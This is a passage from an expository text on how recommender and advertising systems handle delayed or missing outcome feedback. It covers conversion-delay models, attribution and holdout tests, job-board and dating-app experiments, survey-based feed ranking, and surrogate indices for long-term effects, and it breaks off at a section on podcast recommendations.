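Waiting before using each click works better than most papers in this field suggest. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on Criteo's data, a dataset from a Tencent competition, and about 200 million records from Tencent's own advertising system. On all three, waiting for a well-chosen period did better than importance weighting and the methods of Ktena and colleagues, and only the paper's own method did better than waiting.

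That method uses several waiting periods at once. For Criteo's data, it makes five predictions for each click, covering purchases within 1, 7, 14, 21 and 30 days. The one-day model can train on yesterday's clicks, while the 30-day model has complete outcomes but only for clicks at least a month old. Another model learns from old clicks how much weight to give each prediction. It compares the five predictions with those of a "prophet", a model that Li, Pan and colleagues trained as if every outcome had been known immediately. The 30-day prediction was closest to the prophet's for 25% of clicks and the one-day prediction for only 9%, even though, by their count, 60% of purchases came within a day.

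*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) divides purchases into those made on day 1, day 2, days 3–7 and days 8–30. A separate part of the model learns to predict each group, so the parts for early purchases can keep learning from recent data while the parts for later purchases wait for them to arrive.

Advertisers may also want different windows. A games company might care whether a new player reaches a certain level within three days, while a shop might want to count sales for a week. Training a model for every window would be expensive, so Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpolation*, estimate the windows in between from a one-day and a seven-day prediction that Meta's system already makes. For a window of t days, they calculate

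P(t) = (1 − α) × P(1) + α × P(7),

where α is the share of the purchases between day 1 and day 7 that come by day t. In their data, 15.7% of the records had led to a conversion after one day and 18.0% after seven. Assuming exponential delays with their chosen rate of 0.4 per day, α for a three-day window is 0.61, so the estimate is 15.7 + 0.61 × 2.3, or 17.1%. The two other curves they tried give almost the same answer.

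Zhang and colleagues tested the interpolation on 40 days of Meta's advertising data. For windows longer than a day, its error was about 0.3% higher than that of an ideal model that got every outcome without delay. A single model trained to predict all seven windows had an error about 0.7% higher than the ideal. The interpolation was about as accurate as six separate models and used a fraction of the resources.

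### Learning the delay from today's purchases

Today's purchases are a biased sample for learning how long people take to buy. They include slow purchases from old clicks, but the mix of delays also depends on how much advertising there was on each past day. Suppose half of all buyers purchase one day after clicking and half purchase ten days after. If the clicks of ten days ago included 100 future buyers and yesterday's included 400, today brings 50 slow purchases and 200 quick ones. A model that counts them would estimate that 80% of buyers are quick.

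*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video app Kwai. It estimates how many buyers each past day's clicks should eventually produce and uses that estimate when learning the delays. In the example, 50 out of 100 and 200 out of 400 both give the correct share, one half. A separate model learns to predict whether people will buy from clicks that are only an hour old, using the estimated delays to allow for purchases that have not arrived yet.

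*TWICE* compares its method with ten earlier ones on 15.6 million clicks from Criteo and 174 million from its own dataset. The main measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. The table shows how much of the possible improvement five of the methods achieved. A model that ignores purchases after the first hour scores 0%, and a model trained on the true 30-day outcomes scores 100%.

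| Method | Criteo's data | Kuaishou's data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential delay (Chapelle) | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Importance weighting | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Several waiting periods (*Follow the Prophet*) | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Interpolated windows | 49.0% | 42.7% |
| *TWICE* | 81.8% | 72.7% |

AUC on Criteo's data ranges only from 0.835 to 0.843. The ten methods also did not include waiting for a single well-chosen period, which had done better than importance weighting in *Follow the Prophet*, though not as well as combining several waiting periods.

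The live test is more convincing. Li, Sha and colleagues used the new model for 10% of Kwai's traffic for eight days, and calculated the results only after every click had had 30 days to lead to a purchase. Purchases rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% compared with the existing system, which already used a form of importance weighting. The new model predicted 99.0% of the purchases that came, up from 96.1% for the existing system.

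### Purchases that customers send back

All these methods treat a purchase as final, but a customer who returns a product was probably not happy with it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, wanted to predict purchases that people keep. A click's label can then change twice, from no purchase to purchase and then to refund. The delay before a purchase makes the company underestimate kept purchases, while the delay before a refund makes it overestimate them.

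Luo and colleagues released a dataset of clicks, purchases and refunds from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. They found it better to predict purchases and refunds separately, then multiply the chance of a purchase by the chance that it isn't refunded. For example, a 10% chance of a purchase and a 20% chance of a refund give an 8% chance of a kept purchase. A model that predicted kept purchases directly overestimated them by 24%, compared with 4% for the two-step model. Their full method, which also corrects for both delays, improved on the best existing one by 12.4 percentage points on a measure like the one in the table.

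In one of their analyses, Luo and colleagues counted purchases for three days after a click and refunds for six. They acknowledge that refunds can come weeks after the purchase, so some purchases counted as kept will later be returned. Even a kept purchase is only a proxy for satisfaction, since some people never return unwanted items.

### Who gets credit for the sale

We can know that a sale followed a click without knowing whether the click caused it. Suppose a woman clicks a shoe shop's advertisement on a social network on May 1 and another on a news site on May 6. On May 12 she searches for the shop by name, clicks the advertisement above the ordinary results and buys a pair of shoes.

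Last-click credit assigns the whole sale to the search engine. If each company instead claims any sale that follows one of its own clicks, which companies get credit depends on the attribution window, the longest time allowed between click and sale.

| Rule | Social network (11 days before) | News site (6 days before) | Search engine (same day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every click within 7 days | 0 | 1 | 1 |
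| Every click within 30 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a 30-day window, the three companies report three sales, though the shop sold only one pair of shoes. None of these rules measures whether she would have bought the shoes without the ads, which is quite likely because she was already searching for the shop.

A randomized holdout tests this by withholding the advertisement from a randomly chosen group. Suppose 200,000 people search for the shop by name, and the search engine shows the advertisement to half of them. Within 30 days, 5,000 people in that half buy something, compared with 4,500 in the other half, who mostly reach the shop through the ordinary results. The advertisement therefore caused about 500 sales. If 3,000 of the buyers clicked the advertisement last before buying, last-click credit would attribute all 3,000 sales to it. If the advertisement cost $30,000 in total, it would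 appear to cost $10 per sale, but each sale it caused cost about $60. A shop that can afford at most $50 per sale would therefore keep paying for an advertisement that exceeds its limit if it relied on last-click credit.

The holdout can't show whether this particular woman would have bought without the advertisement, and it requires large groups. With 100,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 190 sales, so the true effect is probably between 310 and 690. With 10,000 in each group, the expected difference would be 50 sales and the margin 59, so the shop couldn't rule out that the advertisement had no effect. The test also has to run long enough. If the advertisement only leads people to buy this week what they would have bought next month, a seven-day test counts those purchases as extra sales, while a 60-day test would not.

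Because holdouts are expensive, companies often compare people who saw an advertisement with similar people who did not. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach by trying to reproduce the results of 15 randomized Facebook experiments without their control groups. The experiments covered 500 million user observations and 1.6 billion advertisements shown. Even with detailed data on people's characteristics and behavior, the estimates were often wrong, and usually too high. In half of the experiments, every method tested misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of about three. Advertising systems show advertisements to people who seem likely to buy, and the researchers could not fully adjust for that selection.

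The delay models don't solve this problem, because they predict whether a sale will follow a click. Bids based on a perfect model would still be highest for people who had already decided to buy. The A/B tests of these models don't resolve the problem either. In the Dynalyst test, Yasui and colleagues chose a model at random for each bid, so the same person could see advertisements from both models. The 31% increase is in purchases that followed a click, and some of those customers might have bought without clicking.

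### How the sale gets reported, and when it never is

The shop has to report the sale in a form that the advertising company can match to a click. Usually, the company adds an identifier to the link, and the shop's website saves it in a cookie, a small file in the customer's browser. When the customer pays, code on the confirmation page sends the identifier back with the time and the amount. The shop can also send a list of sales with scrambled email addresses, which the advertising company compares with those of its own users. A holdout requires this second kind of report, or something like it, because people who never saw the advertisement have no click to match.

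Matching by cookie fails when someone clicks on a phone and buys on a laptop, and privacy rules now prevent it in many other cases. European law requires websites to get consent before using these cookies for advertising, and some browsers block cookies that follow people between sites. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. An advertising network can still learn through Apple's own reporting system, SKAdNetwork, that someone installed an app after seeing an advertisement, but the report doesn't identify the person and arrives after a random delay. The network can count a campaign's installations, but it can't link each one to a user's features, and the delay models require that link.

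Chapelle's model and its successors handle late reports by assuming that every sale is eventually reported. If 10% of people buy but only 60% of sales are ever reported, the estimated purchase rate settles at 6%, however long the company waits, because a sale that is never reported looks the same in the data as no sale.

The problem is worse when reporting differs between groups. Suppose iPhone and Android users both buy 10% of the time, but the company receives reports of 30% of the iPhone sales and 90% of the Android sales. The model predicts purchase rates of 3% and 9%, so the company bids three times as much for Android users and shows them more of the advertisements. If the shop has counted its total sales for each group, it can compare them with the reports to work out the missing share and correct for it.

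For many products, nobody reports the eventual outcome. When an assistant suggests a fix for a program, for example, nobody reports whether the program still runs a month later. Every record then contributes 1 − p + pe^(−λa) to the likelihood, which is largest when p is zero, but equally large for any p when λ is zero, meaning that reports of success never arrive. So we can't tell from the data whether the fix never works or always works but is never reported.

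## Job and dating sites, where success means the user stops coming

People who find work through a job site stop using it, at least until they next want to change jobs, and people who find a partner through a dating site ideally never return. But people who give up also leave, and both kinds of departure look the same in the logs.

Suppose 1,000 people join each of two job sites in January, and 700 have left each site by the end of June.

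| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a job and left | 600 | 100 |
| Gave up and left | 100 | 600 |
| Still searching on the site | 300 | 300 |
| Retention | 30% | 30% |

If A's engineers improve its recommendations and another 100 people find work, retention falls to 20%. Engineers who judged the A/B test by retention would reject the improvement. Sessions per user, the metric Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing, would fall as well.

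Finding a job and giving up are what statisticians call competing risks, because whichever comes first ends the search. Each has its own rate, called a hazard, and the two add up to the rate at which people leave the site. The log shows only the total. A site could estimate the two rates separately by contacting a random sample of the people who left. If site A reached 200 of them and everyone replied, about 171 would say they had found a job, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. In practice, many would not reply, and those who did might differ from the rest.

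### How a job site finds out about a hire

Commercial job sites have several possible sources of information about hires, and each misses different people. Public employment services can also use official records.

| Source | What it records | Hires it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer reports | The employer marks an applicant as hired | Hires by employers who simply take the advertisement down, and jobs found elsewhere |
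| Profile changes | The user adds a new employer to an online profile | Hires of people who have no profile or don't update it |
| Surveys | The user says they found work | Hires of people who ignore the question |
| Official records | An employer declares a hire or reports wages | Undeclared work, work abroad and some self-employment |

Errors in the data on hires are systematic. An employer who pays the site for each hire has a reason not to report one. Profile changes capture new jobs better for office workers than for cleaners or farm workers. They can also come months after the hire, so the site needs to correct for the delay, as advertisers do for purchases made long after an ad is seen. A new employer on someone's profile also doesn't show which site, if any, led to the job.

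Most commercial job recommenders are trained to predict something that happens before a hire. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists what several published systems learn to predict. CareerBuilder's predicts applications, LinkedIn's applications and saved jobs, and Indeed's clicks and applications. *Help Me Find a Job* (2018) describes a test at CareerBuilder in which a new recommender sent emails to 350,000 people and the old one to a million. The new one got 12% more responses per opened email, but the team stopped counting responses after 24 hours, long before most employers would have made a decision.

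### The Swedish job board

The economists Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot could follow people much further. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (2023) describes a recommender they built for Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board, which the public employment service runs. They tested it from April 2021 to March 2022.

The recommender learned only from clicks. Every day, it used the previous 30 days of clicks to give each job seeker and each vacancy a list of 128 numbers. It scored each pairing of person and vacancy by multiplying their two lists term by term and adding up the results. Training adjusted the numbers so that the score was high where the person had clicked. People who clicked on the same advertisements ended up with similar lists, so the system recommended to each of them what the others had viewed. Repeated clicks counted as stronger evidence of interest. A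 missing click counted only weakly against a vacancy, because the person might never have seen it.

Each person got up to ten recommendations, with the first four visible at the bottom of the page. To avoid sending everyone to the same employers, Le Barbanchon and colleagues left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the month, which were about 15% of the total.

They randomly chose which half of the 1.9 million users could see recommendations and which half of the 605,000 vacancies could appear in them. The system also calculated recommendations for the users who never saw any, which showed how often people find and click those vacancies without a recommendation.

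To measure employment, the researchers linked the site's logs to official registers of what each person earned from each employer every month. They could do this only for people who had registered as job seekers with the employment service since 2019, about 245,000 in the main analysis. They had permission to link the records for research, so they could evaluate the recommender by its effect on employment. But under the usual reading of European data protection law, the employment service could not use the linked data to run the site, which ruled out training the recommender on employment.

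| Outcome | Change among people who could see recommendations |
|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended jobs | +44% |
| Applications for recommended jobs | +31% |
| Clicks on all jobs | +0.4% |
| Applications for all jobs | No significant change |
| Share with any earnings in the following months | +0.7% (from 60.5% to 60.9%) |

The 44% increase in clicks on recommended jobs in the first row looks impressive because it is measured from a small base. Without recommendations, only about 3% of people's clicks went to the jobs the system would have recommended, so the increase is about 1.3% of all clicks. People offset most of it by clicking less on other jobs.

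The employment effect is about 0.4 percentage points, or one additional person with a job for every 250 who could see recommendations. With about 120,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about the same size, so the result is only just statistically significant. A later version, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports a 0.6% increase in employment.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues also looked at 59 million pairs, each made up of one person and one recommended vacancy. The registers name the employer but not the vacancy, so the researchers counted a success if someone applied for the vacancy and later earned money from that employer. This could include someone who was turned down for the advertised job but hired by the same employer for another. Without a recommendation, about 0.7% of the pairs led to an application and 6% of those applications led to a job,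 so about 4 pairs in 10,000 succeeded. A recommendation raised that chance by about 10%, or 5% in the later version.

Some of the 10% came from people taking one job on their list instead of another. After accounting for this, Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimated that employment in the listed jobs rose by about 2%. The additional applications would have raised it by 3.1% if they had been as likely to succeed as the others, but they were less likely to. A company that counted applications and assumed a constant success rate would therefore have overestimated the benefit by about half.

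Clicks were also a poor guide to which recommendations helped most. Jobs near the top of the list got larger increases in clicks and applications than those further down, but the researchers found no significant difference in employment. The effect on employment was larger for people who were unemployed or had not finished high school, and for less popular vacancies.

### When one person gets the job instead of another

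Comparing people who see recommendations with people who don't can exaggerate the benefit, because the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a town with 600 vacancies, and employers fill every vacancy whatever the job site does. The site shows recommendations to half of them. In that half, 310 people find jobs, compared with 290 in the other half. The experiment shows a 7% gain, but the recommendations only changed who got the jobs. If the site then shows recommendations to everyone, 600 people will still find jobs.

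Job recommendations can raise total employment if they lead people to vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty or taken longer to fill. To distinguish this from displacement, where people with recommendations take jobs that others would have gotten, researchers need some markets where nobody gets recommendations. If people without recommendations do worse in a town where others have them than in a town where nobody does, the others have displaced them.

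In Sweden, Le Barbanchon and colleagues added such a comparison in November 2021. They divided the country, excluding Stockholm, into local markets by commuting area and skill level, and stopped the site from recommending any vacancies in half of them. In the other markets, vacancies that the site did not recommend received slightly fewer clicks and applications, but the difference was not significant. People who saw no recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get a job that the site was recommending to others than one it was not, although they applied for both equally often. The researchers calculated that this competition reduced the 2% gain by less than 0.1 percentage points.

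That is good evidence that displacement was small at this scale, but it doesn't show that employers created additional jobs. Employers with more recommended vacancies did not hire significantly more people. Le Barbanchon and colleagues point out that the experiment may have been too small to detect an increase, since a recommended vacancy received only 2% more applications.

Displacement may grow when more people get the same advice. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, cite a Danish trial in which information about vacancies helped people find work but displaced others considerably when most job seekers in a market received it. Vadore, a project by French researchers and France's public employment service, is now testing this. About 90% of job seekers get its weekly recommendations in some small markets, 25% in others,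 and none in a third group. If job seekers who get no recommendations do worst in the 90% markets, displacement is a serious problem.

### Counting hires in France

Behaghel and colleagues tested La Bonne Boîte, a French public website that uses official hiring data to suggest employers likely to recruit, whether or not they have advertised a job. They emailed about 500,000 job seekers links to specific employers and sent nothing to about 300,000 others.

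A quarter of the people who were emailed clicked on a link. In the next four months, 19% of job seekers found work, with no significant difference between the two groups. The share who found short-term jobs rose by 0.14 percentage points from about 15%, a relative increase of 1%, but a difference this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The Covid lockdown of March 2020 then ended the comparison early.

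Clicks had made the emails look much more effective, partly because people can apply without clicking. In a survey, people who clicked said they had applied to 13% of the employers recommended to them, and people who didn't click said they had applied to 6%. Many would have applied anyway. The emails raised the application rate by an estimated one percentage point, to 7%, and an estimated one in 143 of the additional applications succeeded. A recommendation raised a person's chance of getting a job at the recommended employer by 18%, but from only about 4 in 10,000.

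The same public employment service also helped test a website that gave job-search tips and suggested new occupations and places to look. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues report an experiment with 212,277 people in which users followed some of the tips. According to Behaghel and colleagues, the website had no effect on employment.

### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

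A job recommendation succeeds only if the person applies and the employer says yes. Bied and colleagues compared a ranking based on what job seekers said they wanted with one from a model trained to predict hires. On average, the hiring model's top job ranked 2,027th by what the person wanted. The typical job recommended for fitting someone's wishes had a 2% chance of success, compared with 6% for one recommended by the hiring model.

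To combine the two, Bied and colleagues built a model of what a vacancy is worth to a job seeker. Let p be the chance of being hired after applying, and Δ the amount by which the job is better than the worst one still worth applying for. Personal taste varies by σ. The value of seeing the vacancy is then

p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)),

and the chance that the person applies is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). When applications are rare, as they were here, the value is almost proportional to the chance of applying times the chance of being hired. Suppose 2% of people who see one job apply and 2% of applicants get it, while 1% apply for another and 6% get it. The first job gets twice as many applications, but the second leads to more hires, 6 per 10,000 people who see it compared with 4.

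Researchers tested several rankings by emailing ten vacancies each to 18,947 job seekers in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023. They identified hires from caseworkers' records and from the declarations that French employers must file, where they could link a declaration to an advertised vacancy. In the first test, they found only three hires from almost 190,000 recommendations, too few to compare the rankings. In the second, one of the five rankings seemed to produce more hires than the ranking by stated wishes, but the evidence was weak.

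They therefore used their model to estimate the value of each ranking. The best ranking came from a hiring model that also took into account people's wishes and their likelihood of applying. A ranking trained only to predict applications was nearly as good. So in this setting, training on behavior was only slightly worse for job seekers, although the estimate depends on a model of hiring fitted to very few hires.

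A dating match also depends on both people. If you have a 60% chance of liking someone who has a 5% chance of liking you, the chance that you like each other is about 3%. If the chance is 30% on each side, it is about 9%. A site that ranks people only by how likely you are to like them would put the first person higher, even though you are three times as likely to match with the second. Researchers in Sweden could check their job recommender against earnings records, but there is no public record of first dates to check a dating recommender against.

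### What Hinge asks after a date

Hinge, a dating app owned by Match Group, asks users how their dates went in a short survey called "We Met", introduced in October 2018. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, told VentureBeat that dating apps had data on who matched but none on how the dates went, and that most matches never led to a date.

Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date Even Better* reports that Hinge sends the survey four days after two people exchange phone numbers in the app, because that is how long they take to meet on average. The app asks at most two questions, first whether they met and then how it went, including whether they would like a second date. The other person doesn't see the answers.

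Hinge says it uses the answers to recommend more compatible people. McLeod called a great date the strongest signal that the app had got close to someone's type, according to Global Dating Insights' *‘We Met’ Gives Hinge Feedback on Users’ First Dates*. Hinge's 2026 app store listing still says that, to improve its recommendations, the app follows up with people after they exchange numbers.

This is a much better signal than a match or a long chat, but it misses some of the dates that matter most. People see the survey when they open the app, so someone who has a wonderful date on the second day and deletes Hinge that night may never answer. People who arrange to meet without exchanging numbers in the app don't trigger the survey. And four days is an average, so some people whose date is next weekend will say they haven't met. Unless Hinge asks again, it would record these as failures.

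Engadget (2018) reports that in early tests, 90% of members told Hinge that their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second one. Even if both people answered after every date, the share of dates after which both wanted to meet again could be anywhere from 44% to 72%. Hinge did not release the response rate with these figures. It also hasn't published how much weight its recommendations give the answers, or an experiment showing that using them leads to more second dates or relationships.

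### Whether a dating site loses by succeeding

Six users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in a US federal court on Valentine's Day 2024. *Dateless?* (Ortutay, 2024) reports their claim that Tinder, Hinge and other apps use game-like features to lock people into a "perpetual pay-to-play loop". They argued that the company makes money from compulsive use and expensive subscriptions, so it puts profit ahead of its promise to help people find relationships. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", and Syracuse Law Review's *Designed to be Deleted, or Designed to be Repeated?* discusses the suit's claim of false advertising.

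The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Match Group called the suit ridiculous. According to Top Class Actions, the company argued that countless users had started relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps. That is true of any dating site that works at all, and it doesn't show whether a different design would have helped more people or helped them sooner.

The court never decided who was right. In December 2024 a judge sent the dispute to arbitration, as the apps' terms of service required, and the court case ended a year later, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025).

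The economic argument depends on how many new customers each success brings. Suppose a dating site charges $30 a month. Someone who finds a partner after two months pays $60, and someone who takes eight months pays $240. If the site helps the second person as quickly as the first, it loses $180 and needs three new subscribers who each stay two months to make up for it. A couple who tell their friends how they met might well bring in three people, and a site where nobody meets anyone will eventually get a bad reputation. But the lost subscription appears in the accounts within months, while a friend may sign up years later without mentioning the couple.

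The incentive is a problem even if nobody at the company wants to keep people single. If engineers run many A/B tests and release whatever raises subscription renewals over the next month, they will tend to keep changes that delay success. Referrals won't correct this, because a friend who joins on a couple's recommendation is as likely to end up in one test group as the other.

A site could tie its income to success instead. Match.com once made an offer that sounded similar, guaranteeing six more months free to subscribers who had not met someone special in the first six. A refund would have cost the company money each time the site failed, while a free extension costs it much less and keeps the person on the site. The US Federal Trade Commission sued over the guarantee and the company's cancellation and chargeback practices. Levine (2026), in *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)*,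 reports that Match Group agreed to pay $14 million.

Job sites that charge employers have less reason to keep people searching, because an employer who finds good staff may come back with the next vacancy. But if the employer pays for each click or application, the site earns the same from an applicant with no chance of getting the job.

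## Streaming services and social feeds, where surveys and early signals stand in for long-term value

Return visits are a better sign of value for Netflix or Spotify than for a job site, because someone who enjoys a streaming service has good reason to come back, while someone who finds a job has little. They are still imperfect, because people also return out of habit to things they regret. Return visits also come too late to guide each recommendation. A feed has to pick the next video in a fraction of a second, and whether the viewer is still around in two months depends on thousands of such picks.

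Companies have tried to get around this by asking people what they thought of a video and by looking for early behavior that predicts later behavior.

### Asking a few viewers and predicting the rest

*On YouTube's Recommendation System* (YouTube, 2021) describes how the company's idea of a good recommendation changed. Clicks were a poor guide because people often clicked on videos that weren't what the titles promised. In 2012 the company added watch time as a measure, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also spend hours on videos they later regret watching. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

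Most viewings never get a survey rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have responded. YouTube tests the model on survey responses it kept out of training. That is a sensible check, but it only shows how well the model predicts the responses of the kind of people who fill in surveys.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos on Facebook. Every day, the app asks a random sample of users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't, then reduces each answer to a yes or a no. A small model learns to predict these answers from the main ranking model's predictions about the user and the video. The small model's predictions help rank videos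 for everyone, including people who have never seen the survey.

Meta previously used a set of rules to guess which videos matched people's interests. According to the survey, only 48.3% of the videos the rules picked were good matches, compared with 63.2% for the new model. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were good matches, so rejecting every video would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, and reduced low ratings by 6.8%. Meta also reports better retention.

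In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used such a prediction in a ranking at Meta. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just watched. If the predicted chance of a positive answer, p, is above 0.76, the video's score goes up by a fixed amount α. If p is below 0.38, the score goes down by β × (0.38 − p). Otherwise, it stays the same.

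Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. A video with a score of 1.00 and a p of 0.30 drops to 0.96, while one with a score of 0.95 and a p of 0.80 rises to 1.05 and overtakes it. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosts would be correct, but they accepted 60% for demotions.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts or videos. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. At that correlation, videos predicted to score one standard deviation above average actually score only about 0.2 standard deviations above average. Such predictions are a poor guide to whether one person will like one video, but they can still improve the average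 over many recommendations.

The wording of the question matters too. Several people at the workshop said it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once tried to solve this by labeling the points "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question at the time, but Bakhshi and colleagues have since provided some. In their 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. The effect on complaints was clearer. People reported posts 1.4% less often and tapped "not interested" 2.6% less often.

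YouTube points out that viewers may also be very satisfied with misinformation, such as a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, it therefore also has human evaluators judge how reliable videos are, and their judgments can override survey results.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Meta has noticed that Facebook users sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer similar posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far engagement differs from what users say they want on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person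 followed. They then showed each person both sets of tweets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

People rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Other platforms have found the same, sometimes with large effects. When researchers gave some Facebook users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by an average of 20% over three months. From the time logs alone, we would conclude that people strongly preferred the engagement ranking, but Twitter users' own ratings showed almost no preference.

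The ranking had selected angrier tweets, especially about politics, and more tweets that attacked people on the other side. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed by keeping the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed both calmer and more one-sided.

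That result may depend on the small pool of tweets. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have included few polite tweets from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Predicting next month from this week

Surveys show what people think now. To estimate what people will do in a few months, companies use surrogates, which are early measurements that predict a later outcome.

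Suppose a recipe app lets people save recipes. In the past, 60% of users who saved something in their first week came back the next month, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Currently 20% of new users save something, so retention is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40%, or 44%. The company tests a new design, and after a week 30% have saved something. If savers and non-savers keep returning at the same rates, retention will rise to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 46%. The company can use this estimate to release the design three weeks before it can measure actual retention.

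Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, generalize this to any number of early measurements. The surrogate index is the average later outcome among past users who looked the same early on,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where Y is the later outcome, S is the set of surrogates and X is what was known about each person beforehand. In the recipe app, μ is 0.6 for people who save and 0.4 for people who don't. The company estimates μ from its old records, calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the two groups.

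The answer is correct under three assumptions. First, assignment to the two versions must be random, or as good as random once we account for X. Second, the relationship between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in the old records as in the experiment. Third, the new design may affect the later outcome only through the surrogates, so once we know whether someone saved a recipe, knowing which design they saw should not help us predict whether they will return.

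Now suppose the new design gets its extra saves by covering the screen with a prompt until the user saves something. The additional 10% of users save only to dismiss the prompt, and they still return at the old rate of 40%. Retention stays at 44%, while the surrogate index still predicts 46%. If the prompt also irritates users enough to lower everyone's chance of returning by three percentage points, retention falls to 41%, but the prediction remains 46%.

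The company can discover the mistake only by waiting. If the prompt irritated no one, savers who saw it would return at 53% instead of 60%, because a third of them never cared about the recipe. Athey and colleagues prove that the data their method uses can't show whether the assumptions hold. They give a similar example with advertisements. If clicks on informative advertisements have predicted sales in the past, a misleading advertisement that gets clicks will also get a high sales forecast, even though it sells nothing. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the shop's website, reduces this kind of error.

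The forecast can also fail when the service doesn't nag its users. People with more free time may both save more recipes and come back more often. If saving doesn't itself bring people back, even a well-designed save button will raise the forecast without changing retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement goes up and long-term retention goes down. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one of several attempts to correct for hidden causes.

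Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the later outcomes from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first year and a half predicted later outcomes. When they applied the method to Riverside, their estimate was close to the program's actual long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than the direct measurement's. This was a favorable case because early employment resembles later employment much more than saving a recipe resembles a return visit, and because the data came from sites in the same experiment.

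*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the outcome itself. For example, a platform can use return visits this week as a guide to return visits in six months. They also agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm later. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

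Some agreement of this kind can be automatic, because an outcome averaged over the whole test includes the early weeks. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so tests that run for months are not typical. The experts also named exceptions, including changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When it sent people fewer, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

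One expert described a version of the nagging prompt. A team notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking whether a surrogate works.

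### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to over the next 60 days, but a show released last week doesn't have 60 days of data. If Spotify waits for that data, it can't recommend new shows well until they are two months old. Using clicks instead would favor shows that people try only once because the title is attractive.

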